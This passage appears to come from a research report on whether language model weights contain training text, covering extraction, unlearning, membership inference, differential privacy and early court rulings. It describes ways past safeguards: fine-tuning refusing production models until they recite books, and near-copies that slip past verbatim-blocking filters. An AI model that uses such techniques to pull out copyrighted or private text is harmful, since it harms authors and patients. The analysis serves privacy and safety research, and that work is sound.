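The result applies when rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the data, the program cannot work out their labels from the other examples, and learning one example helps with others of the same kind. It also covers only labels, and a program could remember that one strange photograph shows a bird without storing anything else about the picture.

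Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extend the idea to whole examples. In one of their tasks, each group of examples has its own hidden string of random bits. A training example is the beginning of one of these strings, cut off at a random point and possibly with a few bits flipped. The model later gets another beginning of the same string and must predict the next bit. If it has seen only one example from that group, it can't know which bit it will need to predict or which bits were flipped, so to predict as well as possible it has to store nearly the whole example, including any flipped bits.

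Similarly, if only one patient's note in the training data describes a certain disease, the model may be unable to tell which details belong to the disease and which to the patient. Brown and colleagues point out that the most accurate models in their tasks must memorise the records most likely to be sensitive. Their proofs don't show that anyone could extract the records, but the researchers recovered over 97% of the bits of such examples in experiments with small models on artificial data.

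A model has to memorise less when it has more examples of the same kind. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how quickly the amount falls in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. In one simple problem, the information a model has to memorise is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so ten examples reduce it to about a tenth. In another, each extra example cuts it to about a quarter of its previous amount. The examples have to be different, because a thousand copies of one medical note make the model memorise the patient instead of helping it learn what the disease looks like, as a thousand different notes would.

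It is uncertain how far this theory applies to language models. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments with images and text support Feldman's account, but finds it unclear whether the results extend to typical datasets. Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language. What a model learns about one disease, for example, helps it with another. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare cases can be useful in combination, which would increase the benefit of keeping them.

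In Brown and colleagues' tasks, an accurate model must store a constant fraction of all the information in its training data. By the capacity figures, a model with 8 billion weights has room for less than a thousandth of its training data, so it can't store that fraction of most rare texts. Either ordinary text has much more shared structure than these tasks do, or the models fall well short of the best possible accuracy on rare cases, and probably both are true. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion weights can't reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

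## Does a model still contain a text that it does not repeat exactly?

Weights have limited room, so they may store a text incompletely. The model's output then differs from the original in places. A model may also contain a text that it never outputs. Tests for exact matches miss both cases.

### Scoring a changed sentence

Suppose a hospital note in the training data contains the sentence "The patient arrived on Monday with a high fever and a persistent cough." The table shows scores for two sentences that a model might produce instead.

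| Output | Edit distance | Words in shared runs | Same facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient arrived on Monday with no fever and a persistent cough." | 2 | 11 of 13 | No |
| "On Monday the hospital took in someone with a bad cough and a raised temperature." | 10 | 0 of 13 | Almost |

Edit distance is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The next column gives the number of the original's 13 words that fall in a run of at least five words also found in the output. By both measures, only the first output is a near-copy, but the second is the one that reveals the patient's condition.

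To compare meaning automatically, researchers usually have a language model turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. On one measure of this similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the plot summaries in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* scored 0.66 on average against the passages they summarised, although they contained only about a fifth of the passages' main words. These scores are crude, because a sentence about a high fever and a sentence about no fever may score as similar just because both are about fever.

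The right measure of whether a model contains a text depends on who is complaining. A novelist's publisher cares mostly about the wording, but a patient can be harmed as much by a paraphrase of their medical record as by a quotation from it.

### Near-copies in the output

In studying near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues allow up to five token edits in a 50-token target. Llama 1 13B exactly reproduces the passage from *The Great Gatsby* about one time in seven, and two other continuations with tiny differences have probabilities of 15% and 7%. All the near-copies that their search found have a combined probability of at least 72%. So a user who prompts once will probably get a recognisable copy, though probably not an exact one.

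The total is hard to calculate because there are so many near-copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues use beam search to find the most likely continuations, then add up the probabilities of those that are close enough. The result is a minimum for the total. The table shows the effect for 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B.

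| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Single most probable continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Extraction probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates for Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff stayed near zero, so the looser rule isn't just letting in lucky guesses.

With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* passed the threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 that the sampler considers at each step. In one case, the model added a space after a dash, and it produced that version 78% of the time. The extra space is no reason to conclude that the weights don't contain the passage.

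Measured memorisation can be low even when approximate matches count. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on its second generation of Gemma models, found more approximate than exact memorisation, but the approximate rate was still well below the exact rate for the first Gemma.

### Blocking exact matches

Some developers try to prevent copying by blocking any output that matches the training data. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a strict version of this defence for the GPT-Neo models. Before the model output each token, their program checked whether it would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times in the Pile. If it would, the program made the model use a different token.

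The filter made outputs much less similar to the training text on average, but some were still close copies. The models changed a spelling, some punctuation or a space, or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued with the memorised text. This is expected because the filter changes only which token comes out, not the weights. One forced change in every ten tokens makes five changes in a 50-token passage, which would still count as near-verbatim under Cooper and colleagues' rule.

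Ippolito and colleagues also counted how many passages GPT-Neo had memorised, including close copies. They identified these using BLEU, a machine-translation score based on shared word sequences, with a threshold of 0.75. In the worst case, this doubled the number of memorised passages. They warn that the threshold can miss some copies and include outputs that a human reader might not call copies.

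### Mosaic memory

Near-copies matter in the training data too. For Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, memorisation is like a mosaic that a model assembles from similar texts. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and trained four small models further on data that included altered copies of them. Then they measured how well an observer could tell that the original passage had been in the training data, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect:

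value of an altered copy = equivalent number of exact copies ÷ number of altered copies

| Alteration | Value of one altered copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Order of 10% of token pairs reversed | about 0.53 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

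If 20 websites each carry a press release with a tenth of its tokens changed, the effect on memorization is about the same as that of 12 or 13 exact copies. A developer who counts only exact copies would find one or none.

The paraphrases kept the meaning but had little effect, and that effect seems to come from wording left over from the original. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared about 29 four-token runs with the original on average, and Llama's shared about 8. Replacing 15 tokens at random, which destroys the meaning of a passage, gave a value of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases did. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mostly on wording, though they caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

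Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched part of SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They estimated that a passage with 1,000 exact copies had about 4,000 further variants within 14 edits. Deleting every repeated run of 50 tokens would still leave around 2,500 variants within 20 edits. Some variants come from templates. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, differ in little more than the name and a few figures. These results apply to passages that are already very common, and Shilov and colleagues don't expect a random passage to have many variants.

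### Keeping the fact and losing the sentence

A model can learn the facts in a text without learning its wording. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models learned the birth dates of imaginary people from texts that worded them differently each time. GPT-4.1 wrote a scene from *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and events but in different words, so its weights evidently hold information about the book, even where they may not hold its sentences.

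A near-verbatim copy can also lose the information in the original. A ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit is a near-verbatim copy by edit distance, but it won't reach the same person. Ippolito and colleagues accept that a looser definition of memorisation blurs the line between memorising a text and knowing what it is about. "Paris is the capital of France" appears in countless training documents, and a model that can state this fact hasn't copied any one of them in a sense that would trouble its author. It seems better to ask separately whether the weights hold a text's wording and whether they hold its facts than to look for one score that covers both.

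### Texts that seem forgotten

A model's weights may still contain a text that the model doesn't output at all. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied versions of two models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, saved at different points in training. They picked complex sequences that had appeared only once, early in training. They gave each version 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the sequence's actual next 64 tokens.

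For some sequences, the model's output was more than 50 edits away from the original in one version and fewer than 10 in a later one, although the model hadn't seen them again in between. Across all the sequences, the output moved closer to the original about as often as it moved away, so the model wasn't steadily forgetting them. Leybzon saw similar fluctuations in OLMo.

Duan and colleagues suspected that sequences a model seemed to have forgotten were still in its weights, and that further training had only perturbed them. To test this, they made 200 copies of such a model, added a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and kept the best result for each sequence. This recovered many of the sequences nearly word for word. The same method failed on sequences that the model had seen but never memorised, and on sequences it had not yet reached in training.

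This is strong evidence, because random noise carries no information about any text. Picking the best of 200 copies adds at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, while 64 tokens of ordinary prose take 192 bits at 3 bits per token. Nearly all of the recovered wording must therefore have come from the weights, the prompt and general knowledge of the language. The failures on unseen sequences make it unlikely that the prompt and general knowledge of the language were enough.

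The researchers couldn't reliably recover these sequences with ordinary prompting, even after sampling 200 continuations at each of four levels of randomness. But the model gave the hidden sequences clearly higher probabilities than sequences it had never memorised, so someone who can read the probabilities can detect latent memorisation without adding any noise.

It's less certain that one exposure was enough to cause it. Duan and colleagues counted a sequence as repeated only if another training text shared a run of at least 30 tokens with it, and the mosaic results show that shorter overlaps also contribute to memorization. Their printed examples include an automatic help message from an Ubuntu chat channel and a website's disclaimer about product claims, both of which are the kind of text that exists in many slightly different versions. The two models are also small by current standards.

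### Books that came back after further training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tested its effect on three production models that normally refuse to recite books: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. The test used 81 books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's outputs matched an average of 7% of each book in runs of five or more words, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on other books, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some test books, including single passages of over 460 words.

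Those top figures are somewhat inflated. The researchers pooled 100 answers to every prompt, and when they compared the models' outputs with unrelated books, 11% of the words matched by chance. When they fine-tuned models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by other authors, average coverage was 49%, but about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Roughly 11% of an average book matched in runs of ten words or more, and about 3% in runs of fifty or more. Without negative controls, the short matches are weak evidence.

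GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. Chance can't explain that much long, exact overlap, so the words must have come from somewhere else.

The fine-tuning may have put the reproduced sentences in the weights. The researchers tested this with Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels reproduced about as much of it as models fine-tuned on Murakami's. Woolf died in 1941 and Atwood's novel came out in 1985, so Woolf's novels can't have supplied Atwood's sentences.

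Three results suggest that fine-tuning did more than teach the models to make better use of clues in the prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead, with the same kind of task, the models produced almost no long passages from Atwood's novel, even though the prompts about it were as informative as before. A later abstract of the study calls extraction in this condition "near-zero". Across all 81 books, the amount of information in a prompt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match. More than a third of GPT-4o's matches of over 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt was about.

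With the fine-tuning data and the prompts ruled out, Atwood's sentences must have been in the weights before fine-tuning. This holds regardless of why fine-tuning on real novels works and fine-tuning on machine-written stories doesn't. The control is weaker evidence on that question. The researchers think Woolf's novels were in the original training data, so that training on them again reactivates related memories. But simple machine-written stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style, and the comparison covers only one test book.

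The clearest case is Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from before and after the training that turns a bare model into a chatbot. The bare model reproduced up to 92% of a test book. The chatbot version's coverage of the books was 10.5% to 24.5%, and the low end of that range is no better than chance. After fine-tuning on Murakami, coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The chatbot training had mostly hidden the books, so a test of the chatbot's answers would not have found them.

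*Gemma 2* includes a caveat that saying a model contains its training data doesn't mean people can use ordinary tools to retrieve any example they choose. That is reasonable, but few people claim that every training text is retrievable. If a model reproduces a book after being fine-tuned on another author's novels, the book is in the weights whether or not a casual user can extract it.

### Has unlearning removed the text?

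Suppose an author asks a company to remove a novel from a model. The company could delete the novel from the training data and train again from scratch, but this is very expensive. Unlearning methods instead change the existing weights, usually with a short round of training that makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the novel.

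The natural standard for unlearning a novel is a model retrained without it. If the original model gave a passage a probability of 1 in 100 and the retrained model gives it 1 in 10⁴⁰, the unlearned model should also give it a probability near 1 in 10⁴⁰. A much lower probability, such as 1 in 10⁹⁰, would also be a failure, because it would mean the model is avoiding those particular words and its weights still hold information about them.

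Even the retrained model may still contain the text, because near-copies elsewhere in the training data can supply the same wording. Shilov and colleagues therefore list unlearning among the areas that mosaic memory affects. An author who wants the wording removed needs a reference model that was also trained without the near-copies.

An unlearned model that matches the retrained model's answers may still contain the text in latent form. Evaluators can check for this by training both models a little further on material that doesn't include the text. If the text returns only in the unlearned model, the information was still in its weights.

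Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which saves memory but can undo small changes made by unlearning. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.305 and the compressed file stores weights in steps of 0.05, both values become 0.30. When most of the changes are that small, the compressed model is almost the same as it would be without unlearning. An evaluator should therefore test the compressed version too, especially if people will use that version.

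By these standards, the chatbot training of Llama 3.1 405B only suppressed its books, since further training on unrelated novels brought much of their text back. Unlearning methods that also teach a model not to give certain answers can probably fail in the same way, although the chatbot training wasn't an attempt at unlearning. Output filters also leave any text the model contains in its weights.

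Removing part of the network can work better if the developer has prepared for it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan deleted the neurons they had set aside for repeated texts, which removed some of the information, though much of it apparently stayed elsewhere in the weights. Of these methods, only retraining without the text and its near-copies removes the information by construction. For any other method, the developer should have to show that the text doesn't come back.

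### What a refusal or a filter can show

A chatbot's refusal to recite a novel is almost no evidence about whether its weights contain the text. The refusal is usually a response to the request itself, and the chatbot may refuse just as readily when the book was not in its training data.

A filter that stops an answer midway is more informative. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that for some books, including *The Hunger Games*, *Sapiens* and *The Kite Runner*, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation, along with the book's title and the position of the match. If the filter compares the model's output with known books, it can only stop an answer after the model has begun to produce matching text. A stopped answer is then evidence that the weights contain some of the book, unless the prompt contained the passage or the model was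 quoting a web page. How much they contain is unknown, because the filter cuts off the rest.

A filter that doesn't trigger proves much less than one that does. The model may have no memorized text to reproduce, or its output may differ from the original just enough to pass, as in Ippolito and colleagues' experiments. The book may also be missing from the filter's list. In the fine-tuning study, Gemini's filter made some of its scores lower than the other models' scores, so those lower scores are not evidence that its weights contain less of the text.

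*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also infers from the notices that Google keeps copies of the books in the systems that run the model. A filter can work without such copies, though the inference may be true. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact table that can show whether a run of tokens is on a list without storing the run itself. It occasionally gives a false match but never misses a run on the list. Their table of the repeated runs in the 800-gigabyte Pile took up 1.6 gigabytes. Weights that hold a memorised novel can both recognise a passage and produce its next sentence, while a table like this can only recognise a passage that someone else supplies.

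Filters are also part of the service, not the model. If the company switches a filter off, or someone runs the same weights without it, the model can output the blocked text even though the weights have not changed.

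## What does membership inference show about what weights contain?

Weights can hold traces of a text that are too faint for any prompt to bring out, and membership inference is a way to detect these traces. Whether a text was in a model's training data can itself be sensitive information. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested models trained on hospital discharge records. Finding out that a person's record is in that data reveals that the person was in hospital.

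### A game between a trainer and a guesser

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. The trainer draws a training set from a large pool of examples, trains a model on it and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the trainer shows the guesser an example from the training set (a member), and if it lands tails, one from the rest of the pool (a non-member). The guesser can query the model and must say whether the example is a member.

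Two rates describe how well the guesser does:

true-positive rate = members flagged as members ÷ all members

false-positive rate = non-members flagged as members ÷ all non-members

Carlini and colleagues argue that overall accuracy is a bad measure of a membership inference test. Suppose one test identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, though studies of language models often use 1%. Many studies also report the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

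Even when a membership inference test has a low false positive rate, most of the texts it flags can be ones the model wasn't trained on. Suppose a test flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, and somebody runs it on 10,000 texts. If fewer than about 900 of those texts are members, the test will on average flag more non-members than members.

| | Half the texts are members | One text in a hundred is a member |
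|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 500 of 5,000 | 10 of 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 50 of 5,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a flagged text is a member | 91% | 9% |

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is ten here. The probability of membership after a flag therefore also depends on how likely membership was before the test.

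### The loss test and the likelihood-ratio test

The simplest test flags a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. It works when a model fits its training data better than new data, and *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) shows that this overfitting is enough to make membership detectable. But some texts, such as a standard software licence, are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss test on an image classifier and found it 60% accurate overall. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test ranks as most likely to be training data, only 48% were in the training set.

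Their likelihood-ratio test corrects for this. The tester trains many reference models on random parts of the pool, so that some include the text and others don't. The tester then records the loss of the text in every reference model, fits one bell curve to the models trained with it and another to those trained without it, and calculates

score = height of the "with" curve at the tested model's loss ÷ height of the "without" curve there

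Suppose a patient's note takes an average of 3.00 bits per token in the models trained without it and 2.90 in the models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the note takes 2.88 bits per token in the tested model, the score is about 16, meaning this loss is about 16 times as likely from a model that trained on the note as from one that didn't. One project's copy of a standard licence would score about 1.

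### Early results on language models

In 2024, membership inference seemed hardly to work on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests for telling texts that Pythia models had trained on from other texts from the same sources in the Pile. The models had up to 12 billion weights. Except on computer code, no test reached an AUC of 0.6. The researchers attributed this partly to the models going through a huge training set only about once, and partly to overlap between texts. On average, over 30% of the seven-word runs in a Wikipedia article that the models hadn't trained on also occurred in the training data.

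Other researchers had reported much better results, but their non-members were often newer than their members. When Duan and colleagues switched to newer Wikipedia articles as non-members, the AUC of their best test on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) beat the published tests on eight datasets without using the model. In one dataset, WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members are from 2023 or later. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best published test identified 43.2% of the members, while a simple program that looked only at which words each page contained identified 94.7%. In another of the eight datasets, the members were scientific papers from February 2023 and the non-members were from March. Although the two groups were only a month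 apart, the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a deadline that month. High scores on such datasets are no evidence of what the weights contain, since a test can get them from the date or topic of a text.

### Stronger tests

That left open whether the near-chance results were due to weak tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights to run the likelihood-ratio test properly. They drew members and non-members at random from the same web collection. For models that made one pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. It reached 0.80 for a model with 140 million weights after ten passes over its data. So the weights carry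 a signal that tests using less compute miss, but it is weak under ordinary training conditions.

Capacity helps to explain this. In the 2025 version of *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the loss test's success from a model's capacity divided by the size of its training set. They checked the curve by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on three sizes of training set, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. The curve falls to 0.5 for models trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on nearly 1,900. The prediction applies only to the loss test and to an average text in a collection without duplicates, so it doesn't rule out detecting a novel that appears many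 times in the training data.

### What a single exposure leaves behind

The cleanest evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion weights whose developer has published its training data and their order. The researchers matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, randomly chose one from each pair, and replaced some of the official data with the chosen documents. The released OLMo model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements, so it was an almost ideal reference model, better than any that an outside investigator of a commercial model would have.

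In 4,832 of the pairs, both documents were new to the model and the chosen one was added to the training data only once. In 85% of these pairs, training improved the model's prediction of the inserted document more than that of its partner. Yet at a 1% false-positive rate, the planned test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined version identified 8.8%. No test without a reference model identified more than 1.6%. If only 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99 in 100 documents flagged by the planned test would not have been in the training data.

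Some texts were easier to identify than these averages suggest. With a separate threshold for each source, the planned test identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition also helped, as it did in Hubble. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test identified 14% of papers inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

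Evidence also adds up across documents. When Banaei and colleagues compared the average score of 20 inserted documents with the average for 20 non-members, the AUC was 0.99. A newspaper with thousands of articles can therefore show that a model trained on its work much more reliably than someone who wrote one essay can, provided that it has comparable articles that the model didn't train on. After the training that turns the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

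### Why detection doesn't imply extraction

In this experiment, one insertion saved an average of 0.032 bits per token. A 4,000-token document takes around 12,000 bits to encode at 3 bits per token, so the insertion put only about 130 of those bits into the weights. Comparison with a good reference model can sometimes reveal a difference of that size, but extraction requires a much larger saving. For a 50-token passage, the insertion saves 1.6 bits out of 150. This makes the model three times as likely to produce the exact wording, but the probability is still so low that nobody would ever see it in the output.

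Hayes and colleagues found the same gap in practice. Of the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as the most likely members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. By their measurements, extracting the easiest of these members with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 tries. Morris and colleagues also could extract nothing from models on which the loss test scored 0.97.

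A successful membership test is therefore weak evidence that the weights contain a document. By the estimate above, the weights hold about 1% of the document's information. A successful test could still matter for a medical record, because the record's presence in the training data may itself be the secret, but it gives a novelist no reason to think that anyone could extract the novel from the model.

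### Can a membership test prove that a model trained on a text?

To convince a judge that a developer trained a model on their text, a writer has to show that a membership inference test would rarely flag the text if the developer had not used it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this is impossible for commercial models, because nobody can measure the false-positive rate. The training data are usually secret, and retraining a model without the text would cost too much.

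The obvious substitutes don't work well. Texts from after the training cutoff again differ from the training data in date. An author could compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but other websites quote and discuss the published version, so the model may predict it better even if the developer left the article itself out of the training data.

Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on some scientific papers also made it better at predicting papers they had never inserted into the training data. This gain was almost twice as large as the additional gain from inserting a paper once. An investigator without matched non-members could therefore easily mistake training on the same subject for training on the same document.

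Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how a membership inference test could be challenged in court. An auditor presents a test that flags a sensitive record as training data, and the accused company shows that the test also flags very similar records that were never in the training data. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such tests can show that a model memorised a group of similar examples, but can't reliably show which of them it trained on.

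The tests can also make the opposite error. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the tests usually classed the altered text as a non-member, although it kept nearly all the original information. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership a blurred target for this reason.

Zhang and colleagues suggest ways to get a sound proof. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later, it ranks all one billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model has never trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A test that accepts the top *k* places therefore has

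false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible codes

If the real number is in the top 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. A hidden watermark in the text can work similarly, but neither method helps with articles already online. For those, Zhang and colleagues recommend extracting a long passage from the model.

### Traces of the training order

Developers usually shuffle their training data, and the random order can serve the same purpose as the newspaper's random numbers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this order to test whether somebody has built a model from another developer's weights.

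In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026), one of the researchers, explains why this works by comparing a model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing. Models gradually forget, so texts seen late in training tend to get slightly higher probabilities than earlier ones.

To run the test, the original developer takes a sample of the training texts, gets the suspect model's probability for each, and calculates how strongly the probabilities correlate with the training order. An unrelated model can show a correlation only by luck, because the order was random. The correlations in derived models are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs a lot of texts. With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 texts wouldn't be enough to rule out luck, but with a million texts, luck would produce such a result only about once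 in 10²³ trials.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the chance of a coincidence was at most about one in 100 million. In three of those six, the fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The trace can survive a lot of further training. One OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after another 2.3 trillion tokens. The researchers also found strong evidence that a popular Pythia model had trained on a different version of the Pile from the one in its documentation.

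The test requires the original training order, which few developers publish. If only text from the suspect model is available, the version that avoids retraining needs several hundred thousand tokens of it. The trace may also be weaker for training stages in which the adjustments get steadily smaller. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, early documents had a stronger initial effect on the model, but that effect faded more, and by the end the two differences nearly cancelled out.

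These results show that training leaves traces of far more texts than anyone could extract. But researchers can detect these traces only across thousands of texts at once, so they can't use them to determine whether the weights contain any particular text.

### Differential privacy

A failed membership test doesn't prove that a record left no trace, because a better test might succeed. Differential privacy provides a limit that applies to every possible test. At each training step, the program caps how much any one example can change the weights, then adds random noise. Researchers can then prove that, for any record and any set S of possible models,

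chance of a model in S when training with the record ≤ e^ε × chance of a model in S when training without it + δ

Here ε and δ are numbers that the developer chooses before training, and smaller values give more privacy. If S is the set of models for which a membership test would flag the record, the formula becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a membership test's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε, or about 7.4, times its false-positive rate. A test with a 1% false-positive rate can therefore identify at most about 7.4% of members, no matter how many reference models the tester trains. If a record had a 1% chance of being a member before the test, a positive result can raise that chance to at most about 7%.

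The formula also limits extraction. Suppose a model trained without a patient's note has a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of producing it. With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, training on the note can raise that chance to at most slightly more than 1 in 10 billion, averaged over the randomness of training. This limit is the strongest available reason to say that weights don't contain a record, because it doesn't depend on anyone having tried the right prompt.

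### VaultGemma

Google has trained a language model this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model, which has 1 billion weights and was trained with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It was then the largest open-weight model of its kind. Google's researchers tried to extract about a million training passages from it and found no exact or approximate matches. Every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some.

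The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 770 words. A patient's note that occurs once and fits in one sequence gets the full protection. But VaultGemma's training data include some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. For a text in *k* sequences, the limit is based on e^(kε) instead of e^ε. With two copies, a test with a 1% false-positive rate could in principle identify 55% of members. With three, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits how many members the test could identify.

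Long texts have the same problem. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 127 sequences, so even if it occurs only once in the training data, the privacy guarantee places no useful limit on how well a test could detect it. These are worst cases, and actual tests might be much less accurate. Duan and colleagues add that differential privacy doesn't automatically protect information that other records repeat in different words. A company's secret launch date could leak if hundreds of emails mention it, even though each email is protected individually.

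The noise also makes the model less capable. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's much older GPT-2. The first two rows come from Google's report, and the last comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

| | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
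| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Average factual accuracy of answers on AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Part of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's older training recipe. But Feldman's theory would predict a large loss on trivia. An obscure fact may occur in only a few texts, so a method that limits what a model can learn from each text will also limit how well it learns that fact.

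A less demanding option is to use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. A hospital could then make a strong privacy claim about the patient notes it used to fine-tune a model, but not about the model's original training data. Google's researchers warn that calling the whole model private would create a false sense of security.

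## When do courts and privacy regulators treat weights as copies or personal data?

Copyright lets an author stop other people from copying a work. A company copies its model's weights every time it loads them onto another server, so if the weights contain a song, the company copies the song too. The songwriter can then sue over the weights themselves, even if a filter stops every user from seeing the lyrics. Anyone who stores personal data in the European Union needs a legal basis under data protection law and may have to correct or erase the data on request. These duties apply to any weights that contain personal data.

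By Lemley and Cooper's count, more than a hundred lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright, but courts paid little attention to the weights until November 2025. That month, judges in London and Munich ruled a week apart and reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights counted as copies.

### Song lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, the society that manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine sets of lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT, without web search, for the words of each song by title, then for the chorus or a particular verse. GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced recognisable lyrics with some changes. OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained the models on these songs.

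GEMA won most of its case before LG München I, a regional court in Munich. The ruling is titled *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), or "unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model".

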